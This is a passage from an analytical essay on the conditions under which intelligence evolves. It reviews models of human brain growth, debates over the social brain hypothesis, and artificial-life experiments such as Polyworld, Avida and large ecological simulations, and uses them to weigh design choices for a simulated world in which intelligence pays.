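Boyd and Richerson suspect that our ancestors acquired the capacity for observational learning as a side effect of another ability. Their main candidate is theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs and goals. It may have evolved because it helped individuals predict what others in their group would do. An animal that understands what another is trying to achieve can also understand how the other is doing it, and selection could improve observational learning once there was something to copy.

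### Simulating brains and culture together

Boyd and Richerson's models leave out the size of the brain. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated brains and culture evolving together on three assumptions:

1. Larger brains reduce fitness, other things being equal.
2. Larger brains can hold more useful knowledge.
3. More useful knowledge raises fitness, whether an animal worked it out alone or learned it from others.

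The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Apart from occasional mutations, each individual inherits four traits from its single parent: brain size, its tendency to learn from others, its tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and its ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults. It does not inherit knowledge. It first learns either alone or from its parent. In a second round, which represents a longer youth, it can try again alone or learn from another adult in the group. Some individuals then move to another group, and every individual either dies or survives to reproduce.

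How much an individual learns alone depends on its brain size, while how much it learns by copying depends on what its teacher knows. Copying usually loses some knowledge, but the results vary, and occasionally a copier ends up knowing more than its teacher. If the next generation learns from these lucky individuals, the group's knowledge grows without deliberate invention.

The risk of dying rises with the square of brain size. Without knowledge, a brain of size 10 carries a 1% risk of death, one of size 50 a 25% risk, and one of size 100 certain death. Knowledge reduces the risk, and groups that know more can support more members. This creates a new form of the start-up problem, because a mutant with a larger brain than its parent's cannot fill the extra space by copying its parent, whose knowledge is limited by its smaller brain.

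Muthukrishna and colleagues varied four settings that did not evolve: how faithfully knowledge passes between individuals, how well individuals learn on their own, how much knowledge improves survival, and how strongly reproduction favours the most knowledgeable. They ran each combination five times for 200,000 generations, roughly equivalent to the 5–6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. They counted culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out alone what the average member of its population knew.

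### How narrow the path is

In most runs that began with individuals who learned alone, their descendants still learned alone at the end. In a few, brains, knowledge and groups grew together, each making the others more useful. This required nearly perfect copying of knowledge, because losses compound. After ten successive copies at 85% fidelity, only a fifth of the original knowledge remains, compared with nine tenths at 99%.

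The other conditions were narrow too. Learning alone had to work well enough to produce enough knowledge to copy, but not so well that copying added little. Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to make up for the drawbacks of large brains. Finally, more knowledgeable individuals had to be slightly more likely to reproduce. The tests varied this advantage from 0, where everyone had the same chance of becoming a parent, to 1. Cumulative culture was most common at 0.01 and significantly rarer at both 0 and 0.05. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations evolved larger brains for learning alone, lost the variation that copying could have evolved from, and often died out.

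These figures do not give the probability that a real species will take the path. The scales are arbitrary, and Muthukrishna and colleagues chose which values to test. They also deliberately made social learning difficult, since individuals that tended to copy could miss the second round, so near-perfect copying may be too strict a requirement. The simulation kept copying fidelity fixed, although in nature it could improve as teaching and imitation evolved.

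When all individuals started as copiers, copying could succeed under a wider range of settings, as long as its fidelity was above about 85%. Lone learners still spread quickly at first because there was almost nothing to copy, and copying recovered only after they had built up some knowledge. Someone evolving minds in a computer could avoid part of the problem by starting with creatures that copy, but would also have to give them something worth copying.

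Although the growth reinforces itself, brain size and most other evolving traits had nearly stopped changing by the end of the runs, partly because each increase in brain size carried a larger penalty than the last. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that humans kept accumulating knowledge after reaching such limits by dividing it among specialists and extending education, though they did not simulate this stage.

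Among simulated species that relied mainly on copying, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.42 among those that learned alone. In real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. The match was worse for the length of youth, whose correlation with brain size was only 0.17 among simulated copiers but 0.61 in primates, though the two measures of youth are not quite the same.

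In the Cultural Brain Hypothesis simulation, larger groups offer more knowledge to copy, but the benefit of group size is disputed. When groups of people built paper planes over several experimental generations in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), the smaller populations improved most. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* reports simulations in which large populations tended to lose their advantage as skills became more intricate, except when learners could identify the single best teacher. The Cultural Brain Hypothesis simulation may have come close to this exception, because the ability to choose teachers kept improving throughout.

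### An energy budget for the human brain

Muthukrishna and colleagues measured brains in arbitrary units, while González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to predict the mass of the human brain in kilograms. In their model, a girl divides the energy she obtains among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her acquire more skill, which helps her obtain more energy later. The values for each tissue's energy needs come mostly from measurements.

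In a model of human brain evolution, a female uses her skill in four kinds of challenge. She may face nature alone (an ecological challenge) or with a partner (a cooperative one), compete with another individual, or join a partner in competing with another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried all combinations of the four to find the one that best produced adult brains and bodies of human size. The closest match had 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed 1.31 kg.

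These percentages describe how individuals obtain energy, not how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the model, ecological challenges enlarge the brain, while cooperation shrinks it because an individual can rely on her partner's skill instead of growing a large brain herself. Competition between individuals makes energy harder to get as rivals improve. Depending on how skill turns into energy, this competition produces either a smaller brain or a larger brain on a body too small for a human. If competition is moderately frequent, individuals may stop investing in brains and bodies and reproduce early.

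In the model, human-sized brains evolved only if additional skill kept bringing large benefits as a young individual learned more. Culture could explain this, since there is always more to learn from a group that knows a lot. But McElreath (2018) noted in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the model does not include culture, so the connection remains speculative. He also found that some results depended on details, such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and saw no clear implications for other species.

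The first version of the model predicted only the end point of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) modelled the path to it and found that the brain tripled in size without direct selection for larger brains. Selection favoured a greater number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. A challenging ecology and seemingly cumulative culture shaped development so that the same genetic changes increased both follicle number and brain size.

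This conclusion follows largely from how the model works. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the model gives everyone the same chance of survival at every age and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so a larger brain cannot directly save anyone's life. In the guppy experiment with a predator, however, large-brained females survived better. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say that future versions of the model could include direct selection on brain size or skill.

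They also compared the model with fossils. The model reproduces a long childhood and adolescence with mostly correct timing. This is better evidence than the match in adult size, because González-Forero had chosen the shares of challenges to produce that match. But the simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and the simulated brain sizes of two earlier human species, *Homo ergaster* and *Homo habilis*, rise and fall implausibly. For Neanderthals, the best fit is 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges. This would mean that modern humans worked together twice as often as Neanderthals, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data that could confirm it.

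In the model, the period during which learning is beneficial starts to lengthen after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. This agrees with analyses of stone tools that place the beginning of cumulative culture in the Middle Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago. But tools are hard to interpret. In *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Peter Richerson told Walker that one criterion for cumulative culture, that a tool takes more than six steps to make, seemed arbitrary.

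In both the simulation of culture and the energy model, human brains grew because skill brought large rewards from the environment, and strong competition between individuals did not help. The models seem to conflict on the effect of other people, who make larger brains worthwhile in the simulation of culture but unnecessary in the energy model. This may be because someone has to store a copied skill in her own brain but can benefit from a partner's skill without learning it. Living with others would then favour larger brains when they teach and smaller ones when they do the work. Neither model tests this, because the simulation of culture has no joint work and the energy model has no teaching.

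### The case for social life

Both models conflict with the social brain hypothesis, a popular explanation that goes back to Nicholas Humphrey and Robin Dunbar. According to this hypothesis, brains grew mainly to deal with other members of the group. An animal that lives with others has to keep track of allies and rivals, and to deceive without being deceived. Its rivals would become cleverer in response, and this coevolution could explain why human brains grew so large.

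The main evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that the demands of social life drove the evolution of large brains, is the correlation between brain size and group size in primates. The correlation does not extend to most other animals. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) examined 1,886 bird species and found that social bonds and territorial behaviour were related to brain size in directions that did not support the hypothesis. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) found that ecology, especially diet, was consistently associated with brain size in primates, with some support for social life as well. In carnivores, home range size mattered most.

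Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* found 44 studies relating brain size to behaviour, social life or ecology, which used many different measures of each. Different parts of the brain may also have evolved for different reasons. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, the distance a primate species travels each day, a sign of how hard food is to find, predicted whole-brain size much better than population density did. The two had similar effects for the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain.

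As with parental care, the correlation between brain size and group size does not establish the cause. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, the correlation appeared because larger groups had more to teach, even though nobody had to manage relationships. This might explain why the correlation is clear in primates, which copy a lot, and weak in other animals.

Social life may still have been essential at the beginning. If theory of mind evolved for handling rivals and allies, and observational learning developed from it, then social competition helped our ancestors cross the adaptive valley even if it did not drive the later growth of their brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues also consider this possible. Human-level intelligence would then depend on two kinds of selection acting in the right order, which is another reason to expect it to be rare.

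### Whether the first arrival keeps others out

Perhaps there is room for only one species with human-level intelligence. The first to evolve it could take the best land and food, and kill or outcompete any species that approached its intelligence. Ecologists call this niche pre-emption. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, which fits this idea, although researchers still debate what role modern humans played. But Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans, so they do not count as a second independent origin.

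Humans appeared too recently to explain in general why no other species evolved human-level intelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, dates *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and the first clear evidence of complex multicellular life to about 600 million years ago. Humans have therefore existed for only 0.05% of that time and cannot have prevented other species from evolving such intelligence during the rest. Even the genus *Homo*, which originated about 2.8 million years ago, has existed for less than half a per cent of that time.

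South America provides another test. Monkeys, including the ancestors of today's capuchins, lived there for more than 30 million years before people arrived within the last few tens of thousands of years. Even without human competitors, they did not develop cumulative culture on anything like the human scale. Pre-emption might explain why no second species is catching up now, but not why the first took so long to appear. A simulation could avoid pre-emption by running several populations in separate worlds.

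### Whether general intelligence is worth much

Klotz doubts that general intelligence is as valuable as humans think, and uses this doubt to argue for caution in building artificial minds. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because measures such as technology favour humans, who chose them. Cyanobacteria have existed for some three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years with little change in form. That is about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which may already be able to destroy itself.

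This comparison is uneven because *Homo sapiens* is a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of several genera that replaced one another over time. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with mammals or vertebrates, which also have a very long history. The examples also include only survivors, and countless lineages without general intelligence died out. *Homo sapiens* is only 300,000 years old, so it could not have a long record whether or not intelligence helps it survive.

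How long intelligent species last cannot explain why intelligence seldom evolves in the first place. Selection depends on how many descendants individuals leave now, so it could favour intelligence even if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves later. Early extinction could explain the rarity of intelligence only if such species had repeatedly appeared and then vanished. Nobody has found the remains of another lineage with human-like tools, though a short-lived one might have left few traces.

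Klotz argues more convincingly that flexible intelligence is wasteful in a stable, predictable environment. It also doesn't seem to have been a spectacular success at first, judging by his population figures. There may have been only a few hundred thousand humans 70,000 years ago. There are now over eight billion, with more accumulated knowledge but no larger brains.

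## Designing a world in which intelligence pays

The designer of a simulated world decides what penalty each neuron carries, how long creatures live, what they can sense, how large the world is and where food is found. The designer also decides whether creatures meet others they would benefit from outwitting, which skills are rewarded, and whether survival or a test score determines who reproduces. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but most measured behaviour far simpler than planning, so their experiments are better evidence of how selection responds to these choices than of how to evolve a mind.

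### The price of neurons and the length of a life

Having more neurons carries no penalty in a simulation unless the designer adds one. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved neural networks that played games against each other, and subtracted a penalty from each network's score for the neurons it had. Apart from chance, an extra neuron could then spread only if it raised the score by more than its penalty. Polyworld's creatures also normally use energy for every neuron and connection. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, turned off this energy use for his main experiments so that energy would not constrain the wiring of the creatures' brains.

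If a simulation doesn't penalize extra neurons, brains can grow by drift, and their size is a poor measure of how useful they are. But a large penalty can block the first steps, because a mutation may add a neuron long before later mutations make it useful. None of these experiments tested several penalties in the same world, so nobody knows which works best.

Large brains can be a disadvantage even when a simulation doesn't penalise them. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, imposed no such penalty and gave all the creatures in a run brains of the same size. In a medium-sized world, two of the four populations with the largest brains (three layers and about 78,000 weights) died out. Two-layer brains with 9,000 to 61,000 weights all did about equally well. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that evolution takes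 longer to find useful behaviour when there are more weights to adjust.

Researchers have studied lifespan less. In Polyworld, a gene sets each creature's maximum lifespan, and in Bejjani and colleagues' world creatures take more damage as they age, but neither study compared long lives with short ones. The best guide is still the break-even arithmetic for animals, which applies only to creatures that can learn. Longer lives give creatures more time to learn but leave room for fewer generations. A run of two million time steps contains about 2,000 generations if each lasts 1,000 steps, but only 200 if each lasts 10,000. As with the octopus, it may be more efficient to make skills quick to learn than to make lives long.

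The energy parents give their young also matters. In some early Polyworld runs, parents did not have to give any. According to Williams, this produced "indolent cannibals", which stayed almost still, mated and ate each other. Each birth created food without using the parents' energy, so they did not need to search for it. In later worlds, the offspring's energy came from their parents.

### What the creatures can sense

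Bejjani and colleagues studied the senses most thoroughly. Their world is a grid of cells with land and water, and its creatures need water, energy and a material called biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes. A creature needs biomass to build the body of each offspring, and it leaves its own biomass behind when it dies.

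A creature that has gathered enough resources can copy itself, with a small random change to every weight in its brain. One that runs short of water or energy loses health and dies. Creatures earn no points for their actions. The standard brain has about 22,000 weights and no memory. It turns current sensory input into probabilities for nine actions: resting, moving forward, turning left or right, eating any of the three resources, attacking and reproducing.

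All creatures sense their own condition and the contents of their own cell. On a map with a beach, Bejjani and colleagues also gave some populations a compass. In a typical run without a compass, creatures multiplied in the water, and some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. As they died, almost all the biomass gradually moved from the water to the land. The remaining population starved, and the last creature died after about 185,000 steps.

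A typical population with a compass began to shrink in the same way. But after about 150,000 steps, some creatures started walking inland, eating the biomass left by the dead, and returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted until the run ended at two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining", and count it as having evolved if loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

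They ran each combination of sense and world size four times:

| Cells per side | Creatures at the start | Runs with mining (compass) | Extinctions (compass) | Runs with mining (no compass) | Extinctions (no compass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

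To test vision, Bejjani and colleagues used an ocean map, let creatures attack each other, and gave some of them a view of the surrounding seven by seven cells. In the largest ocean, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 creatures and blind ones about 23,000. Sighted creatures spent half their actions eating and 29% moving, while blind ones spent 39% eating and 43% moving. Sighted creatures attacked about a quarter as often as blind ones, but killed 0.73 creatures per attack, compared with 0.24 for blind ones.

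The higher kill rate suggests that sighted creatures had evolved to aim. It is weaker evidence of hunting, because the researchers counted kills but didn't measure how much of their victims the killers ate. Blind creatures in smaller worlds sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they crowded together and a single attack hits nine cells. When attacks did half as much damage, creatures attacked much less and populations grew larger.

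More information helped only up to a point. Creatures that could see three by three cells behaved much like blind ones, and those that could see nine by nine did no better than those that could see seven by seven. Bejjani and colleagues explain that a distant object seldom changes the best next action for a creature without memory. A designer who wants better eyesight to be an advantage would therefore probably have to provide memory as well.

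### The size of the world and its population

Bejjani and colleagues write that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, but their mining results mostly support a weaker claim. Creatures with a compass mined even in two of the four smallest worlds, though one of those populations later died out. One population without a compass also mined in a world 256 cells across, which started with an unusually large number of creatures. The clearest case of mining that needed space was in populations with the simplest brains, which had a single layer. These populations mined consistently in worlds 512 cells across but all died out in worlds 256 cells across.

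Larger worlds mainly made the runs more reliable. In a further 192 runs, populations in worlds 128 cells across died out at about 25 times the rate of those in worlds 512 cells across. Mining began about six times as fast in the larger worlds. A compass had a stronger effect, speeding up the start of mining about 35-fold, although the uncertainty is large (roughly 14- to 89-fold).

Vision also helped more in larger worlds. Sighted populations were 1.3 times as large as blind ones in oceans 128 cells across, 1.7 times at 256 cells, 2.2 times at 512 and 2.8 times at 1,024.

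A large population can survive an early disaster that would wipe out a small one, and it produces more mutations. Bejjani and colleagues add that a locally successful variant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves time for others to develop elsewhere. They also tested whether a large world just behaves like the average of many small ones, by dividing the same total area and number of creatures into four large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. With a compass, all four large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones developed mining, but the small ones often failed.

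This rules out simple averaging, but a large world could still work like sixteen small ones that creatures can move between. If each small world had a 50% chance of discovering mining, the chance that all sixteen would fail is 1 in 65,536, and a success in one could spread to the rest. The sixfold increase in speed is compatible with this, since the larger worlds had sixteen times as many creatures. A designer might therefore do as well with many small worlds that exchange a few migrants, although nobody here compared that design with a single large world.

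The starting number of creatures did not affect how often mining evolved. In worlds 256 cells across, populations that began with 128 to 8,192 creatures soon approached the size the food could support. Food supply mattered much more. As Bejjani and colleagues raised the share of cells that began with biomass from one sixteenth to one half, peak populations rose from about 1,600 to 5,400, mining became more reliable and fewer populations died out.

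Mining also evolved across a wide range of mutation sizes, in at least three of four runs with mutations from a fifth to about two and a half times the usual size. With mutations a tenth of the usual size, populations adapted too slowly and died out. They also died out at ten times the usual size, presumably because offspring no longer behaved much like their parents.

### Where the food lies and when it changes

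Long trips evolved on the beach because food and water were in different places. The shape of the land also mattered. When creatures had a compass and the world was 512 cells across, mining evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on a strip of land between two seas, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues point out that a creature on the island or the strip can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while around a lake the right direction depends on where it is standing.

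In Yaeger's early Polyworld runs, several layouts each rewarded a single habit. In worlds with no edges and plenty of food, creatures constantly ran straight ahead, eating and mating. In worlds with walls, they ran along the walls, where mates were easy to find. Where falling off the edge was fatal, they spun in tight circles, which let them search a small area without much risk. None of these strategies needed much of a brain. A designer who wants to reward intelligence should check whether a creature could thrive in the planned world by doing one thing all its life.

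Williams tested difficulty more systematically, with three Polyworld environments called Simple, Forage and Poison. He measured how well the evolved brains combined tight local clusters of neurons with short connections between clusters, how close their activity was to the boundary between order and chaos, and how effectively they processed information. All three had already increased more under selection in Polyworld than in matched runs where genes changed at random, and they increased further as the environments became harder.

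This is the most direct evidence here that a harder world produces more elaborate brains. But these measurements, like neural complexity, are only a stand-in for intelligence. The world must also keep getting harder. In Polyworld runs reported in 2008, neural complexity grew mainly while populations were adapting to their surroundings, then levelled off.

Neither study varied how often the rules of the world changed. Polyworld populations have evolved to follow a moving patch of food, but a creature could do this without learning, by walking towards any food it sees. The theory and the fruit fly experiment suggest that learning would give creatures an advantage if the good foods changed from one generation to the next but stayed the same within a lifetime. This change would have no effect on learning in Bejjani and colleagues' world, because its creatures' brains cannot change after birth.

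### How far foraging is from general intelligence

The creatures in these large worlds are nowhere near general intelligence. Without memory, they cannot recall where they found food, notice that a plan has failed or learn from another creature. Mining needs only a few fixed responses, such as walking inland when well supplied with water and towards the sea when not. This behaviour is closer to that of the two-weight creature that turns towards a smell than to a crow's, even though the brain is thousands of times larger. Bejjani and colleagues did not test whether the evolved creatures' skills carried over to a new kind of world.

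Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that the work is not aimed at a new way of engineering AI in the near term. He wants to know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and whether that needs a huge world or only a well-designed small one. "We don't know yet," he says. His team is now spreading its worlds across several processors to make them larger. The largest so far took only 10 to 14 hours on one processor, but a more detailed world would need far more computation.

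### Partners who may cheat

Other creatures can make a simple world demanding. McNally and colleagues tested this with repeated games in which two networks choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each network gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. They also used the snowdrift game, in which a network facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting.

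Each network received both players' scores from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations could add or remove neurons, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory. In every generation, all 50 networks played each other, and those with higher scores, after the penalty for neurons, had more offspring. The researchers ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

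An invented example shows when neurons are worth paying for. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, so it needs at least a little brain. Always defecting needs none. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds, a share x of a network's partners play tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat averages 6 points a round against itself and 1.9 against a defector. A defector averages 2.5 against tit-for-tat and 2 against another defector. The advantage of tit-for-tat, before the price of neurons, is

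x × (6 − 2.5) + (1 − x) × (1.9 − 2) = 3.6x − 0.1

If all partners defect, tit-for-tat loses slightly. If 10% of them play tit-for-tat, the neurons are worth having as long as the penalty for them is below 0.26 points a round, and if half do, the limit rises to 1.7. But when nearly everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat scores no more than a network that always cooperates, which avoids the penalty for the neurons. Networks that always cooperate can then spread until defectors return to exploit them.

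The simulations went through similar cycles. Selection for more neurons was strongest while cooperation was rising from the level expected in a single game, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. Some networks evolved strategies that resembled tit-for-tat but often forgave one or more defections. Others cooperated at first to get their partner to cooperate, then defected.

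Complex strategies also increased selection for further complexity, because they made partners harder to outwit. In the snowdrift game, selection for neurons was stronger when more networks resembled tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were already cooperative. Populations with larger networks cooperated less on average in that game, although their level of cooperation also varied more.

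These results seem to conflict with the energy model of the human brain, in which cooperation made brains smaller. The results may differ because partners in that model only contribute skill, while partners in McNally and colleagues' games may cheat, which makes it useful to keep track of them. If so, a designer should include partners who are worth cooperating with but who may cheat.

McNally said in Scientific American's *Cooperative Neural Networks Suggest How Intelligence Evolved* that the simulation was "confirming" that the old idea of social life driving brain evolution works. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it produced any real animal's brain. The networks had only two possible moves and at most twenty of the neurons that the researchers counted to measure intelligence. A network with more of these neurons can behave in more complex ways, but not necessarily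 more sensibly.

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers what others believe and want, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In their evolutionary simulations, cooperation emerged because of this agent. This suggests that the ability to understand others can be valuable once it exists. But the researchers built this ability into the agent, so their result does not explain how selection would produce it.

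### Rewarding the steps on the way

Selection may never find an advanced ability, even a very useful one, unless the world also rewards simpler ones. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in Avida, the world of self-copying programs. Their target was a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, and EQU needs at least five uses of it. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

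Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic functions. A program that performed a logic function received more processing time, so it could copy itself faster. The two simplest functions each doubled its processing time, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so performing all nine functions increased a program's processing time by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

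Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. The populations rewarded only for EQU produced more variants, an average of about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so EQU may be able to evolve without rewards for simpler functions, but it clearly does so much less often.

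The researchers then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions in every possible combination. EQU evolved at least once under each of these 36 sets of rewards, and in 124 of 360 populations (34%) overall. It evolved in 46% of populations when every function was rewarded, but the difference could be due to chance. So the designer doesn't need to find one correct sequence of steps, as long as enough useful steps remain.

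Not every step has to be an improvement, either. Lenski and colleagues traced the complete ancestry of one program that evolved EQU. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation had destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU, and when they reversed the harmful mutation, the program lost EQU. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way. A designer who copies only the best performer in each generation would discard such variants.

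Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built from simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good reply to people who doubt that evolution can produce complex features, but it leaves a problem for anyone trying to evolve intelligence. Logic functions can be ranked by how many operations they need, but nobody has a similar list of the abilities that lead to planning or language. Even with a reward at every step, more than half of the populations failed to evolve the function.

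### Survival or a test score

The most general design choice is whether creatures reproduce by surviving in their world or by scoring well on a test. Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, argues for survival. He writes that there is no agreed way to measure intelligence across species, and that a population selected on a single number tends to find tricks that raise the number. He proposes that creatures should have to gather the material for their offspring themselves, in a world where nothing can be created from nothing. Hahm reported no experiment of his own, but Bejjani and colleagues later built a world much like the one he proposed.

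Selecting for survival also allows shortcuts, as the joggers and cannibals of Polyworld showed. Hahm takes up a suggestion by the computer scientists Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley that every individual should meet some non-trivial requirement before it can reproduce. This excludes the least demanding ways of life without ranking the individuals that meet the requirement.

An existing IQ test would be the simplest test, but it would fail because a network would evolve that answered those particular questions and could not solve others, as Nick Bostrom explained in a mailing-list post, *Re: Genius dogs*. By a rough calculation, this could easily happen, since the answers to 60 questions with eight options each take up 180 bits, while a standard brain in Bejjani and colleagues' world holds about 360,000 bits in its weights.

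Shulman and Bostrom's smooth series of increasingly hard tests would therefore need a large supply of new problems and a way to grade them. The computer scientist Shane Legg worked on both. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned informal definitions of intelligence into a mathematical measure, which scores an agent across all computable environments:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

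Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much. Simple environments therefore dominate the score, but an agent can score very high only by doing well in many different environments.

No program can calculate K in general, so a practical test has to use a sample of environments. Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010) describes a talk in which Legg presented an automatic version that could test AI programs in more than 1,000 environments. He did not specify the full set, saying that would take a 50-page paper. A designer could start a population on environments with short programs, move on to longer ones, and draw new examples each generation so that memorised answers are useless. Difficulty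 may not rise smoothly, however, because a slightly longer program can generate a much harder problem.

A world can also combine selection by survival with selection by test score, as Yaeger's early Polyworld runs and Avida did. None of these experiments compared the two methods in the same world, so the choice between them rests more on argument than on evidence.

The confidence ratings below refer to how well the evidence supports each choice, and several apply only to much simpler abilities than human intelligence.

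| Condition | Choice that seems to help | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of neurons | Low enough for early improvements to pay | McNally and colleagues found selection for more neurons despite a penalty, but did not compare prices | Low |
| Length of life | Long compared with the time needed to learn | Break-even arithmetic and comparisons of animals; no simulation varied it | Moderate for animals, low for simulations |
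| Senses | Enough information to choose a better action | Compass and vision experiments by Bejjani and colleagues | High for foraging |
| Size of world and population | Large, or perhaps many small worlds with migration | Fewer extinctions and more reliable mining in Bejjani and colleagues | High for foraging, unknown for learning |
| Layout of food | No single habit works everywhere | Polyworld's simple habits, and more elaborate brains in harder worlds in Williams | Moderate |
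| Change | Between generations more than within a lifetime | Theory and the fruit fly experiments | Moderate |
| Social partners | Worth cooperating with, but able to cheat | Cooperation games of McNally and colleagues | Moderate for small networks |
| Intermediate rewards | Rewards for several simpler skills | EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations with them and 0 of 50 without in Lenski and colleagues | High for logic functions |
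| Who reproduces | Survival with a minimum requirement, or varied and graded tests | Arguments by Hahm and Bostrom; no direct comparison | Low |

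## Recognising when selection has stalled at good enough

Even in a well-designed world, an evolving ability usually rises for a while and then levels off. The designer then has to work out whether the population has stalled, meaning that growth has stopped for good although selection continues, and why. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, reducing the energy neurons use won't help creatures that already collect all the available food, and a larger population won't help if an extra neuron would use more energy than it brings in.

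### A model of where growth stops

An invented model shows how the task and the price of brains together determine the stopping point. Suppose a creature's ability is a number x, and its fitness is

1 − e^(−kx) − cx

The term 1 − e^(−kx) is the benefit from the task. It rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches its upper limit of 1. A smaller k makes the task harder, because a creature then needs more ability to get the same benefit. The brain lowers fitness by cx, or c for each unit of ability.

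A little more ability raises the payoff at a rate of k × e^(−kx) and costs c. Selection favours the increase while the gain exceeds the cost, so growth stops where they are equal:

x = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 1 and c = 0.05, growth stops near x = 3.0. The creatures then get 95% of the possible payoff, lose 0.15 in fitness to their brains and have a net fitness of 0.80. Halving c to 0.025 moves the stopping point to 3.7. Returning c to 0.05 and making the task harder, with k = 0.5, moves it to 4.6.

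Making the task harder adds more than twice as much ability as reducing the penalty on the brain, but it leaves the creatures with a fitness of only 0.67. Someone who compared them with the original population by fitness alone would conclude that the original, less able creatures had done better.

Greater difficulty helps only up to a point. With the original penalty on ability, ability peaks at about 7.4, when k is about 0.14. Lowering k further to 0.06 makes growth stop near 3.0 again. When k is 0.05 or below, the drawbacks of even a little ability outweigh its benefits, so none evolves.

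*Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) uses a benefit curve of the same shape for cell traits, but without a penalty. Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for many traits, but the numbers above have no units and only illustrate the logic. The model also assumes that ability can always grow in tiny useful steps, which is often false.

### Four causes and their signs

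Fitness may have saturated, so that greater ability no longer increases it. *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution* describes a natural example, an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make the amino acid leucine. The fitted curve implies that halving the normal enzyme's performance lowers fitness by only about 0.03% and that doubling it raises fitness by about 0.02%. A simulated population in this position scores close to the maximum on its task, and its most able members leave no more offspring than the rest.

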